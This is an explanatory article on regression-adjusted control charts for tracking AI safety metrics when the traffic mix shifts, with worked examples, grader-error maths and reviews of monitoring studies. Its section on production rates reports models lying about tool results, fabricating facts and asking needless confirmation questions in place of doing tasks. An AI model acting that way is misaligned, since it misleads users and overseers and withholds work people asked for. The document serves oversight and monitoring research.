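# Regression-adjusted control charts for AI safety metrics when the traffic mix changes

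## What a regression control chart is and why changing traffic calls for one

A regression control chart is a graph for judging whether a process has changed when outside conditions also affect its results. For each period, it shows a measured quantity beside the value that a fitted equation predicts under that period's conditions. An ordinary control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, compares the quantity with a fixed average instead. The regression version comes from industrial statistics of the 1950s and 1960s, when managers wanted to know whether costs and working hours were too high for the amount of incoming work.

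Anyone who runs a deployed AI system has a similar problem. Suppose a grader (a person, a classifier or a language model) reads a sample of a company's chatbot responses and counts those that show some defined unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a scam. The rate of these responses, usually per 100,000, is the company's *safety metric*. It depends both on the system and on what people use it for, which changes, for example when a school term starts, a game studio becomes a customer or the chatbot gets a new tool. The rate can rise because more of the traffic is risky, even though the system is no worse. It can also stay flat because easier traffic offsets a real decline in the system. A regression control chart can separate changes in the system from changes in traffic if its equation is right, and most of the difficulty is in getting that equation right.

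### Shewhart's chart

Walter Shewhart drew the first control chart at Bell Labs in 1924. He wanted to distinguish the ordinary scatter of a stable process, which statisticians call common-cause variation, from assignable-cause variation, which has a particular cause that an engineer could find and remove. Time runs along the horizontal axis, a *centre line* marks the average of the process, and *control limits* lie above and below it, usually three standard deviations away. In the simplest reading, which *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* sets out, a point between the limits counts as common-cause variation and needs no action, while a point outside them is an alarm that prompts a search for a cause.

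Using such a chart takes two stages. In the *baseline period* (Phase I in quality control), the user estimates the average and the spread from past data judged to be normal. In the *monitoring period* (Phase II), the user holds those estimates fixed and compares new data with them. Lima-Filho, Pereira and colleagues (2020) point out in *Process monitoring using inflated beta regression control chart* that charts built from different baseline data perform differently, so two teams watching the same process can get different false alarm rates.

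Even a perfectly stable process produces false alarms. If the data follow a normal distribution and the limits sit at three standard deviations, 0.27 percent of the points, or one in 370, fall outside the limits by chance. The number of periods until an alarm is the *run length*, so the average run length here is 370 periods, or about seven years with one point a week. After a real change, the average run length should be short. A lasting shift of three standard deviations produces an alarm within two points on average, but a shift of one standard deviation takes about 44 points, most of a year of weekly data. These figures assume a normal distribution. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most a ninth of the points fall outside three standard deviations.

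A Shewhart chart has one centre line, the average for all periods, and any movement of the average counts as a change in the process, whatever the reason for it.

### Mandel's chart and its predecessor

A fixed centre line doesn't work for a post office, because the hours its staff need to handle and sort the mail rise and fall with the amount of mail, and the chart would raise alarms in every busy season. In 1969 B. J. Mandel published *The Regression Control Chart*, which combined Shewhart's limits with a regression line to control man-hours when the workload varies but is "highly correlated with the manhours".

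The construction is short. From the baseline period the user takes pairs of figures, the mail volume $v$ and the man-hours $h$ of each period, and fits a straight line:

$$h = a + b\,v$$

The differences between the actual hours and the line are the residuals, and their standard deviation $s$ measures how much the hours scatter once volume has had its effect. The limits then lie at a distance of $k$ standard deviations from the line:

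$$a + b\,v \pm k\,s$$

On a graph of hours against volume, the limits are two sloping lines parallel to the regression line. For each new period, the user checks whether the hours fall between the limits at that period's volume. The user can instead plot the residuals over time between two horizontal limits, which gives the same alarms and looks more like a Shewhart chart.

In an invented example, the line for one office is 500 hours plus 3 hours for every thousand pieces of mail, with limits 240 hours above and below it. The line is at 1,700 hours in a week with 400,000 pieces and at 2,300 in a week with 600,000. If the office uses 2,000 hours in both weeks, the first point is 300 hours above the line and the second is 300 below it, so both are outside the limits. On a Shewhart chart with its centre line at 2,000 hours, both points would be on the centre line.

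Mansfield and Wein (1958), in *A Regression Control Chart for Costs*, described a chart for the managers of a freight yard eleven years before Mandel, who usually gets the credit for the method. Their chart used multiple regression, with several explanatory variables, which is closer to what an AI system needs than a single measure of volume. They wrote that the idea was "not new" even then, though published examples were hard to find.

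Opinions differ on how widely the method spread afterwards. Hayati (2017) subtitled *Regression control chart for two related variables* "a forgotten lesson", while Lima-Filho and colleagues call the method widely used. They may disagree partly because the idea goes by other names. In hospitals and banks, where patients or customers differ a good deal from one another, statisticians speak of "risk adjusted" charts. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) formalizes these compactly. While the process is in control, the average outcome $Y$ for a case with measured features $X$ is $X\xi$, where $\xi$ stands for the regression coefficients. From some unknown moment on, the average is $\Delta + X\xi$. The chart is designed to detect the shift $\Delta$ while allowing the features to vary from case to case.

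According to Saleh, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Critique of Auxiliary Information-Based Process Monitoring Methods*, the term "regression-adjusted chart" began with a narrower design by Douglas Hawkins in 1991, in which the user regresses every quality variable on all the others and charts each set of residuals. Here the term covers any chart that removes the predicted effect of measured conditions before it applies the limits. It does not cover the "auxiliary information" charts that Saleh and colleagues criticize. Those charts also use a second, correlated variable, but their designers assume that its mean is known and never changes. Saleh and colleagues show that when the mean does change, false alarms can multiply and real changes can go undetected, and they advise against using such charts at all. The assumption would fail for AI traffic, since changes in the traffic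 are the reason for wanting a chart. Mandel's chart does not need the assumption, because the user reads off the actual volume every time.

### A safety metric in place of man-hours

When Mandel's chart is adapted to a deployed AI system, the safety metric replaces man-hours and the *traffic mix* replaces mail volume. The traffic mix is the share of the period's use that comes from each user group, prompt type and tool setting. A *covariate* is any measured feature of the traffic that helps predict the safety metric, and a *stratum* is a class of traffic whose rate is estimated separately.

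Take a chatbot with three strata. In the baseline period, general chat has 20 unwanted responses per 100,000, role play has 300, and tasks in which the system uses tools have 100. General chat makes up 70 percent of responses, role play 10 percent and tool tasks 20 percent. The overall rate is the average of the three rates, weighted by their shares:

$$0.70 \times 20 + 0.10 \times 300 + 0.20 \times 100 = 64$$

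Now suppose role play doubles to 20 percent of the traffic and general chat falls to 60 percent. The overall rate rises to 92, even though the rate within each of the three strata is unchanged. A change like this, in the strata's shares of traffic but not in their rates, is called a *mix change*. To someone who compares 92 with the old average of 64, it looks as if the system has become 44 percent worse.

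In a third week, general chat makes up 80 percent of traffic, role play 5 percent and tool tasks 15 percent. At the old rates, the total would be 46. But suppose a faulty update has raised the rate of unwanted responses in every stratum by 40 percent, bringing the total to 64.4. This is *degradation*, a rise in the rate on the same kind of traffic. On a chart with a fixed centre line at 64, the week would look normal.

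| Week | Chat / role play / tool tasks (percent) | Observed rate | Observed ÷ fixed average of 64 | Rate expected for this mix | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 / 10 / 20 | 64 | 1.00 | 64 | 1.00 |
| More role play | 60 / 20 / 20 | 92 | 1.44 | 92 | 1.00 |
| Easier traffic, worse system | 80 / 5 / 15 | 64.4 | 1.01 | 46 | 1.40 |

The expected rates in the table follow from a regression equation of the kind that Mansfield and Wein used, with two explanatory variables. If role play has $p$ percent of the traffic and tool tasks have $q$ percent, with general chat taking the rest, then

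$$\text{expected rate} = 20 + 2.8\,p + 0.8\,q$$

Each percentage point of traffic that moves from general chat to role play adds 2.8 unwanted responses per 100,000, and each point that moves to tool tasks adds 0.8. These two numbers correspond to Mandel's slope $b$. The *expected count*, the number of unwanted responses that the baseline model predicts for the current mix, is the expected rate multiplied by the number of graded responses. In the third week, the easier traffic lowered the rate by 18 per 100,000 and the degradation raised it by 18.4. Only a comparison with the expected value can show both changes.

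The adjustment corrects the comparison but doesn't add data, so a single week may still not be enough to show a degradation. Suppose the grader looks at 100,000 responses a week and the counts vary only by chance, though production rates usually vary more than that from week to week. Then 64 unwanted responses against an expected 46 would lie just inside limits of three standard deviations. With a million responses a week, the same degradation would be far outside them.

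Adjustment also narrows the question to whether the system itself has got worse. In the second week people still received 92 unwanted responses per 100,000, and it made no difference to them that the system was no worse than before. A company that looked only at the last column of the table would see 1.00 and might leave the role-play problem alone while it doubled in size. The raw rate measures how much unwanted behaviour reaches users, so there seems to be no good reason to keep only one of the two rates.

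An example from water monitoring shows how much the choice can matter. In *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026), a regression explained about 39 percent of the variation in the acidity of water samples. Samples that had raised an alarm without the regression no longer did so with it, because their dissolved oxygen levels explained their unusual readings. But dissolved oxygen is also a measure of water quality, and three samples stood out on that measure alone. Whether the water was acceptable depends on why the oxygen levels changed, which the adjusted chart cannot show.

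The last two columns of the table depend on the *stable-relationship assumption*, which is that the link between the covariates and the safety metric stays as it was in the baseline period unless the system degrades. In the example, this means that role play has 300 unwanted responses per 100,000 in any week when the system has not degraded. But the role-play category covers many different kinds of conversation. If the new users in the second week had wanted darker stories than the old users, the rate for role play might have risen to 400 with no change in the system, and the difference would have appeared on the chart as degradation. The assumption was safer in Mandel's case, because a thousand letters take about as much sorting in March as in April.

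### What AI monitoring has and lacks

People who monitor AI systems have been asking for this kind of tool. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It lists "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap, meaning an area that has had too little attention, in checking whether a deployed system still works as intended. Participants asked whether anyone had set baselines at all, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. In quality control, these correspond to a baseline period and control limits.

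Rao and colleagues also name "detecting performance degradation and drift" as a single barrier, although the two problems call for different responses. In one paper they review, drift means only a change in the data from before deployment to after, which is close to a mix change. One workshop participant asked how to detect that a model has become "stale", which is close to degradation. Other participants said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly.

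The publication records what practitioners said they were missing, mostly in the spring of 2025, and does not test or recommend a particular chart. Rao and colleagues think AI monitoring may be overlooking relevant methods from other fields because researchers there have framed them differently. A chart for postal man-hours would be a fair example of such a method.

Yao Xie, a statistician at Georgia Tech, has made the connection to quality control outright. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that keeping a deployed language model trustworthy is a problem of statistical process control. In this scheme each completed interaction yields a score $Z_t$ for some property of interest, such as safety or calibration (how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy). A detection statistic $W_t$ summarises the scores so far, and the alarm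 comes at the first moment when it exceeds a threshold $b$:

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t) > b\}$$

The user chooses $b$ to keep false alarms rare under a reference regime, which serves the same purpose as the baseline period on a Shewhart chart. After an alarm, the operator might recalibrate the system, audit it, send cases to human reviewers or switch off a feature.

Xie lists more things that can drift than is usual in machine learning, including the prompts, the model, the retrieved documents, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy. All of these can bring about a new "regime", and the procedure is meant to detect any new regime. If the score were simply whether a response is unwanted, the extra role play of the second week would be a change of regime and the alarm would be correct. A regression chart like Mandel's instead treats the extra role play as a known condition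 and subtracts its effect. Xie leaves room for this by suggesting that the chart may need to monitor changes in the distribution of the score *given the past*. Conditioning on the current traffic mix as well would lead to the regression chart. The paper is a short discussion piece that argues for process control from the structure of the problem. It has no data or worked chart, and it doesn't measure how well such monitoring performs on real traffic.

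It would help more to see a chart from an AI developer that plots a weekly safety metric from production against the count expected for that week's traffic mix, with control limits. No published example has turned up, though companies may well keep such charts internally. Mansfield and Wein's 1958 remark about cost charts seems to apply again. Most of the evidence on how regression charts behave therefore comes from post offices, freight yards, hospitals and simulations, where there has often been more reason to expect a stable relationship between conditions and results than there is with chatbot traffic.

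## Defining the safety metric and keeping its measurement constant

The chatbot in the running example has 64 unwanted responses per 100,000. That number depends on what the company counts as unwanted, which responses it looks at and how often its grader is wrong. If any of these changes between the baseline period and the monitoring period, the points on the chart will move even if the system and its traffic stay the same.

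### What to count

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports production rates for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, based on grading about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven are mostly disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The main aim was to forecast rates before release by replay (regenerating responses to past conversations), but the measured rates are also useful by themselves.

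| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Confirmation hacking (needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |

For GPT-5.4, the rates run from 2.2 to 322, with fabricated facts the highest. The lowest rate is for reasoning in which the model writes that someone is testing it, which isn't a harm in itself. Self-harm is the next lowest, at about 4.

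These figures are a good reason to chart each important behaviour separately rather than use a single metric for all unwanted behaviour. Between the two models, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled, while the rate of confirmation hacking fell by more than half. The 20 rates for GPT-5.4 add up to about 1,440, so if the self-harm rate doubled, the total would rise by a quarter of one percent, which is too little to notice.

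The metric also needs an exact definition. Williams and colleagues count a ChatGPT response as "fabricated facts" only if the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, indicates that the information is untrue, so honest mistakes don't count. The grader therefore has to see the reasoning, and what it sees is part of the definition. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, hid the reasoning from the grader when they forecast production rates from public chats. On average the forecasts became only a little worse, but for concealed uncertainty the error roughly tripled. If a company stopped storing the reasoning halfway through the year, it would be measuring something different from then on, even if it kept the metric's name.

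Severity is harder to handle because a plain count treats a mildly insulting reply the same as a death threat. Charting mild and severe cases separately is simpler than giving worse responses more weight. With weights, a single response weighted at 100 could make the week look bad, and limits designed for counts would no longer apply. The most serious failures are too rare for any chart, and each one deserves a separate investigation.

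Williams and colleagues count responses, and their grader labels only the last response in each sampled conversation. Counting conversations or users instead can give very different numbers. Suppose 100,000 conversations have ten responses each, and 640 of the million responses are unwanted. If each unwanted response is in a different conversation, the rate is 640 per 100,000 conversations, but if they come in groups of five, it is 128. The conversation rate also tends to rise when conversations get longer, even if no single response has become riskier. A rate per user is probably closest to what the public would like to know, but it requires linking responses to accounts, and OpenAI removed account identifiers before the analysis. The response is the most convenient unit for a regression chart because it has one prompt type and one tool setting, while a conversation may include several of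 each. Harms that build up over many turns, such as emotional dependence, are better measured per conversation.

### Which responses to grade

The sample of production traffic should be random. OpenAI also keeps a set of "challenging prompts", taken from production because earlier models misbehaved on them. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9 percent of the hate prompts in that set, while its production rate for hate was 38 per 100,000, about 400 times lower. This gap matters because the two rates didn't move together. In the 13 cases where a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the failure rate on the challenging prompts changed in the same direction in 7. A company may still grade more of its risky traffic than of the rest if it knows the sampling probabilities and uses them to weight the results.

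The metric also depends on which traffic is excluded. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, the programming interface, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They present their rates as representative only of the remaining traffic. Conversations with attachments were excluded because of a technical limitation. If engineers fixed it and added these conversations to the sample, the metric would cover traffic that the baseline did not. It would be safer to treat them as a new stratum with its own baseline.

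It is easy to overlook whether the metric counts harmful responses that a filter blocks before the user sees them. Excluding them measures what reaches users, but a better filter can then hide a worse model. If they are included, the metric measures the model itself but makes a well-protected product look dangerous. Either choice is defensible as long as it stays the same.

### How much the rates vary from week to week

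The sampling windows in the OpenAI study range from two to 14 weeks. The study sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. It sampled about 200,000 for each earlier model, over 14 weeks for GPT-5 (August to November 2025), four weeks for GPT-5.1 and seven for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.4 sample gives the most precise average but the least information about normal variation, and Williams and colleagues left it out when they compared weekly rates.

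In that comparison, the median variation in a category's rate was greater within one model's deployment than between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, variation between deployments was greater, so the largest changes came with new models. Someone who compared one week before a release with one week after it would often mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the release.

Some of the ordinary variation may come from changes to the system rather than from traffic, whose effect a regression chart could remove. Williams and colleagues warn that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during a deployment confound the comparison. The system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model, so changing it changes the system, and a chart for degradation should respond to that change. The company should log the date of every system-prompt update.

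Chance must also account for some of the variation. If the GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over the 14 weeks, there were about 14,000 a week. At GPT-5's rate of 5.6 per 100,000, they would produce less than one self-harm response a week, so a jump from none to two would not be meaningful. Sexual content, at 69 per 100,000, would produce only about ten cases a week, and counts of six and fourteen would both be unremarkable. Nobody has yet divided the weekly variation into chance, traffic and changes to the system, as a regression chart tries to do.

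### How grader errors enter the rate

All these rates are counts of what a grader flagged. Let $r$ be the true share of unwanted responses, $s$ the grader's *sensitivity* (the share of unwanted responses that it flags) and $f$ its *false-positive rate* (the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake). The flagged responses consist of the unwanted ones that the grader catches, $s\,r$, and the acceptable ones that it wrongly flags, $f(1-r)$. The observed rate is therefore

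$$p = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts from the same equation, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests.

Suppose the chatbot's true rate is 64 unwanted responses per 100,000, the grader's sensitivity is 0.8 and its false-positive rate is 20 per 100,000. Out of 100,000 responses, the grader catches 51 of the 64 unwanted ones and wrongly flags 20 others, so the observed rate is about 71. If the vendor then updates the grader and the false-positive rate rises to 50, the observed rate rises to 101, a 42 percent increase with no change in the chatbot. This is about as large as the 40 percent increase in the previous section, which came from a faulty update that made the chatbot worse in every stratum.

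By the usual standards, this grader is very accurate both before and after the update, judging 99.98 percent of acceptable responses correctly at first and 99.95 percent later. A validation set of 1,000 acceptable responses would produce an average of 0.2 false positives before the update and 0.5 after it, so it would almost certainly not reveal the difference. When a behaviour is rare, a tiny error rate on the many acceptable responses can affect the measured rate more than anything else.

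Errors can also hide a degradation. If the true rate rises by 40 percent, to 89.6, while sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.57, the observed rate stays at 71.

For a control chart, though, a stable grader matters more than an accurate one. As long as $s$ and $f$ stay constant, the observed rate is a shifted and compressed version of the true one, and the chart still works. The 40 percent degradation shows up as a rise from 71 to 92, or 29 percent, which is harder to detect but still visible.

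One can also solve the equation for the true rate:

$$r = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, with $s$ and $f$ estimated from human-labelled responses. Fiedler shows that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Here the denominator is nearly 0.8, and the difficulty is in the numerator. If the grader wrongly flags two of 10,000 responses that people have labelled acceptable, the estimate of $f$ is 20 per 100,000, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 72. At the upper end, all 71 flagged responses could be false positives. If the company keeps using 20 after the true figure rises to 50, the corrected rate comes out at about 101 instead of 64.

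### Why adjusting for traffic doesn't help

A regression on the traffic mix predicts how the observed rate changes when the strata's shares change. Changing the grader doesn't change the shares or the prediction, so its whole effect appears in the gap between the observed and expected rates, where degradation also appears. The following table applies the formula to the three strata of the running example, treating their rates as the true rates.

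| Stratum | True rate | Observed, $f$ = 20 | Observed, $f$ = 50 | Observed after 40% degradation, $f$ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 20 | 36 | 66 | 42 |
| Role play | 300 | 260 | 290 | 356 |
| Tool tasks | 100 | 100 | 130 | 132 |
| Total at the baseline mix | 64 | 71 | 101 | 92 |

The strata offer some evidence of the cause, but it isn't conclusive. The new grader adds 30 to the rate in every stratum, which nearly doubles the rate for general chat and barely changes it for role play, while the degradation adds most to role play. However, a real fault could also affect all traffic equally, and a new grader could be stricter about fiction than about anything else.

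Adding the grader's version to the regression as a covariate doesn't solve the problem either. The regression would attribute to the new version whatever else changed on the date it was introduced, including any degradation. To estimate the version's effect separately, both versions have to grade the same responses.

Grader errors can also depend on the traffic. Suppose the false-positive rate is 10 per 100,000 in general chat, 90 in role play and 20 in tool tasks, which averages 20 at the baseline mix. If role play doubles at the expense of general chat, the average rises to 28 even though the grader hasn't changed. A chart with a separate baseline for each stratum can correct for this, because the role-play baseline already includes its false positives, but it can't correct for unrecorded changes within a stratum, such as a change of language.

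Such differences seem to be common. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge the same responses in English and in five translations. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on whether a response was safe had an alpha of 0.80 across languages for violence and similar topics, but 0.46 for topics such as financial advice. On the advice questions, Command-A's verdicts matched 98.7 percent of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every response the same verdict. The judges also disagreed with one another. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe. The study has no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show which verdicts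 were wrong. Inconsistency is still a problem for a chart, since the rate may move simply because more users start writing in Hindi.

A grader's accuracy can also depend on which model it is judging. Fiedler found that Mistral Large was clearly better at telling right from wrong answers to biology questions when the answers came from Qwen 2.5 than when they came from Gemma 3. These were exam answers, not safety judgments, but the result suggests that a new chatbot version could change a grader's error rates even if the grader stays the same.

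### Safety classifiers on shifted inputs

Many companies grade with safety classifiers, smaller models that score each text for harmfulness. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect a change in the inputs from the scores alone. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. In each of 800 runs, a stream of harmless prompts switched to altered ones, such as paraphrases or prompts in a mixture of languages. In 694 runs (86.8 percent), the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a parallel stream without a switch. But the new prompts were mostly harmful, so a working classifier should have scored them differently from the old ones. Leong therefore describes the monitor as detecting a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

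A second test is closer to the problem of changing traffic. Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, and ran the monitor for one classifier on them. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. When Leong set the alarm threshold on representative traffic, the rate fell to 2.6 percent. Creative writing caused most of the problem. The classifier had scored 62 percent of the creative prompts as unsafe, and the rest still had unusual scores after Leong removed those. Some of the 62 percent may really have been harmful. Still, a company with a lot of role play should expect this kind of grader to score that traffic differently, and should collect its baseline from its own traffic rather than from a clean benchmark.

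### Keeping the grader constant

The obvious remedy is to freeze the grader. Williams and colleagues graded all four models with GPT-5 Thinking under fixed instructions, before and after release. Keeping the same named model is not enough. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) proposes locking the model version, the full prompt, the scoring criteria, the example answers, the decoding settings and the tools, and treating any vendor update as a new grader. It cites an audit of software that drafts doctors' notes, in which changing only the grader's instruction raised the share of suspected errors the grader confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 percent.

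A frozen grader can still score the same text differently after a model update if it reads the model's embeddings, the internal vectors that represent a text, instead of the text itself. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier and added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update. Its ability to separate toxic from harmless comments fell to chance, while its stated confidence dropped only 14 percent. By their own formula, random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 0.6 of the vector's length, which turns the vector by roughly 30 degrees, not the one degree or so they report. They also concede that real updates may behave differently. The experiment doesn't show how often real updates break such classifiers, but a grader that reads only the text avoids the risk.

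Vendors retire the models used as graders and change some without notice. A fixed reference set can reveal these changes. People label a few hundred stored responses once, and the current grader re-scores them at regular intervals. The chatbot can't affect these responses, so if the scores move, the grader has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this by secretly replacing one Gemini model with another as the grader of response quality. With 200 reference items, and one of them re-scored for every five new items, the procedure detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 7 percent of runs. Li also changed the grader's prompt to make it stricter, which made the product look worse. On the first dataset, the procedure correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

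Li's judges gave scores on a scale, so nearly every item carried some information. But for a behaviour with a rate of 64 per 100,000, a random set of 200 responses would probably contain no unwanted ones. The company has to choose the set deliberately, including known unwanted responses to track sensitivity and borderline acceptable ones, where new false positives are most likely to appear first.

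When the company replaces the grader on purpose, it can run the old and new versions side by side. Zhang and Yang (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* with three pairs of models that scored machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one, although many people assume that newer graders are stricter. The new Gemma was stricter on purpose-built test cases but not clearly stricter on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score but still wrote sensible, specific comments on each. Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 scores before any switch. If only the average score has changed, a correction is enough. If the order of the items has changed, the new grader has to score the old items again. If the new grader gives nearly everything the same score, nobody should use it.

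Two hundred scores are too few to reveal a rise in false positives from 20 to 50 per 100,000, so both graders should score a full week's sample. With 100,000 responses, the old grader flags about 71 and the new one about 101, and people need to read only the responses on which the two differ. If the company has kept the responses from the baseline period, it can score those with the new grader too and compute a new baseline. OpenAI did something similar for its challenging prompts, recomputing GPT-5's results after the graders had changed.

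### Human audits and a chart of disagreement

The easiest way to check the grader continuously is to have people read the responses it flags. With the original grader, reviewers would confirm 51 of the week's 71 flagged responses. With the changed one, they would confirm 51 of 101. The share confirmed falls from 72 percent to about half, which reveals that the grader has changed, while the number confirmed stays the same. A company that plots confirmed cases instead of flagged ones is therefore largely protected against false positives, but its reviewers have to read about a hundred responses a week.

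Missed cases are much harder to find. The grader passed about 13 unwanted responses among the 100,000, so someone who read 1,000 unflagged responses a week would find one about every eight weeks. Random audits are slow for rare behaviours, but they remain the only direct check on failures that nobody thought to put in the reference set. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that auditors not know the grader's verdict. They cite a mammogram study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. For the chatbot, this means mixing unflagged responses in with the flagged ones.

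In the same article, Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a chart for the grader itself. Clinicians would review a sample of cases that an AI judge had already assessed, and a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart, which adds up departures from an expected level, would track how often they disagreed with the judge. As on a regression chart, the expected level would depend on the cases, so the chart would allow for more disagreement in a week with many difficult ones. The article includes no data or worked example of the chart.

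Overall disagreement is a crude measure when failures are rare. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with human reviewers on 99.94 percent of the chatbot's responses. Disagreement can also rise for reasons other than grader drift, including a change in the system, as Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge. In the running example, there are 33 disagreements per 100,000 responses if the reviewers are always right. A 40 percent degradation raises that to 38 with the same grader, because there are more unwanted responses to miss, while the rise in false positives raises it to 63. The chart would be much more sensitive to this kind of grader drift than to degradation, but an alarm alone would not show which had occurred. Reviewers also make mistakes. In one audit that the article cites, three urologists who applied the same guidelines to the same consultations had only slight to fair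 agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so a new team of reviewers could also set off the alarm.

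## Choosing which features of the traffic to adjust for

Each covariate in the regression removes some difference between weeks from the chart, so the choice of covariates determines which changes can still cause an alarm. The right choice depends on what the company wants to know. The total rate measures how much harm users encounter, while the observed-to-expected ratio measures how the system behaves on comparable traffic. *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification in Quality Measurement* (2023), guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, says that adjustment is meant to show how hospitals would compare "if hypothetically they had the same mix of patients".

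To put both on one graph, the company can convert the ratio into a rate:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \text{baseline rate} \times \frac{\text{observed}}{\text{expected}}$$

In the week with easier traffic and a worse system, the total rate is 64.4 and the adjusted rate is 89.6 (64 × 1.40). The traffic mix causes the gap between the two lines.

The adjusted rate still depends a little on the current mix, because a fault raises it more when the affected stratum has a larger share of the traffic. Suppose an update doubles the role-play rate to 600 and changes nothing else. The ratio is then 1.47 at the baseline mix, 1.65 when role play has 20 percent of the traffic and 1.33 when it has 5 percent. A comparison of the size of two alarms should therefore include the rates within the strata.

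### Two charts of the same process

In *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates*, Marshall and Mohammed (2007) compared unadjusted and risk-adjusted charts of deaths after heart bypass surgery at 27 New York hospitals over ten years, to see how often adjustment changes the alarms. The adjusted charts produced 16 alarms, and the unadjusted charts produced ten of those 16. They call this good agreement and conclude that a hospital following its own death rate may not need adjustment.

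Their table is less reassuring for a safety team, which cares mainly about increases. The crude charts matched all six of the adjusted charts' signals of unusually low mortality but only four of their ten signals of high mortality, and they gave four high signals that the adjusted charts did not. The mix of patients within a hospital also rarely changed much from one year to the next. A chatbot's traffic mix can change in a week, so its crude and adjusted charts should disagree more often.

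An unadjusted chart can signal a change when only the traffic mix has changed, as a study of breast-cancer screening shows. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) used a CUSUM chart to track an AI model's sensitivity, the share of suspicious or malignant mammograms it flagged, which was about 68 percent overall. They drew 200 batches of 1,000 images from a hospital dataset. The first 100 batches had roughly the usual mix of patients, and in the rest they raised one group's share by 30 percentage points. When they added patients aged 80 or over, for whom the model worked less well, the chart detected the change within two batches, after four false alarms in the first 100. When they added Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, it detected the change in one batch, after one false alarm.

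The model was the same in all 200 batches, so the result is a mix change in the terms used here, although Kundu and colleagues describe it as a permanent degradation in sensitivity that calls for adjustments to the model. A chart with a separate baseline for each age group should have raised no alarms, except by chance. But a clinic whose patients are getting older would miss a larger share of cancers, and an adjusted chart alone would not show that. The Pacific Islander result is weaker evidence because the dataset has only 67 positive images from that group, and Kundu and colleagues warn that such small numbers make the sensitivity estimates unreliable.

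An adjusted chart can still be sensitive to the mix. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found more false alarms when the average patient's risk was lower.

### Adjust for what arrives with the request

A covariate should describe the incoming request, for example by user group, language, product or prompt type, and should not be something the model's own behaviour affects. Otherwise, when the model gets worse, the covariate changes and raises the expected count, so the chart shows only part of the degradation.

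Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain the problem with diagrams of causes and effects. If a faulty update lengthens conversations, and long conversations produce more unwanted responses, the diagram is

$$\text{system} \rightarrow \text{conversation length} \rightarrow \text{unwanted response}$$

If a faulty update changes the length of conversations, and length affects the rate, then conversation length is a *mediator*, a variable through which the update acts. Including it in the regression blocks the effect that the chart is supposed to detect, which Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias. The user's language also affects the rate, but a faulty update doesn't change which language people use with the chatbot this week, so adjusting for language doesn't block that effect.

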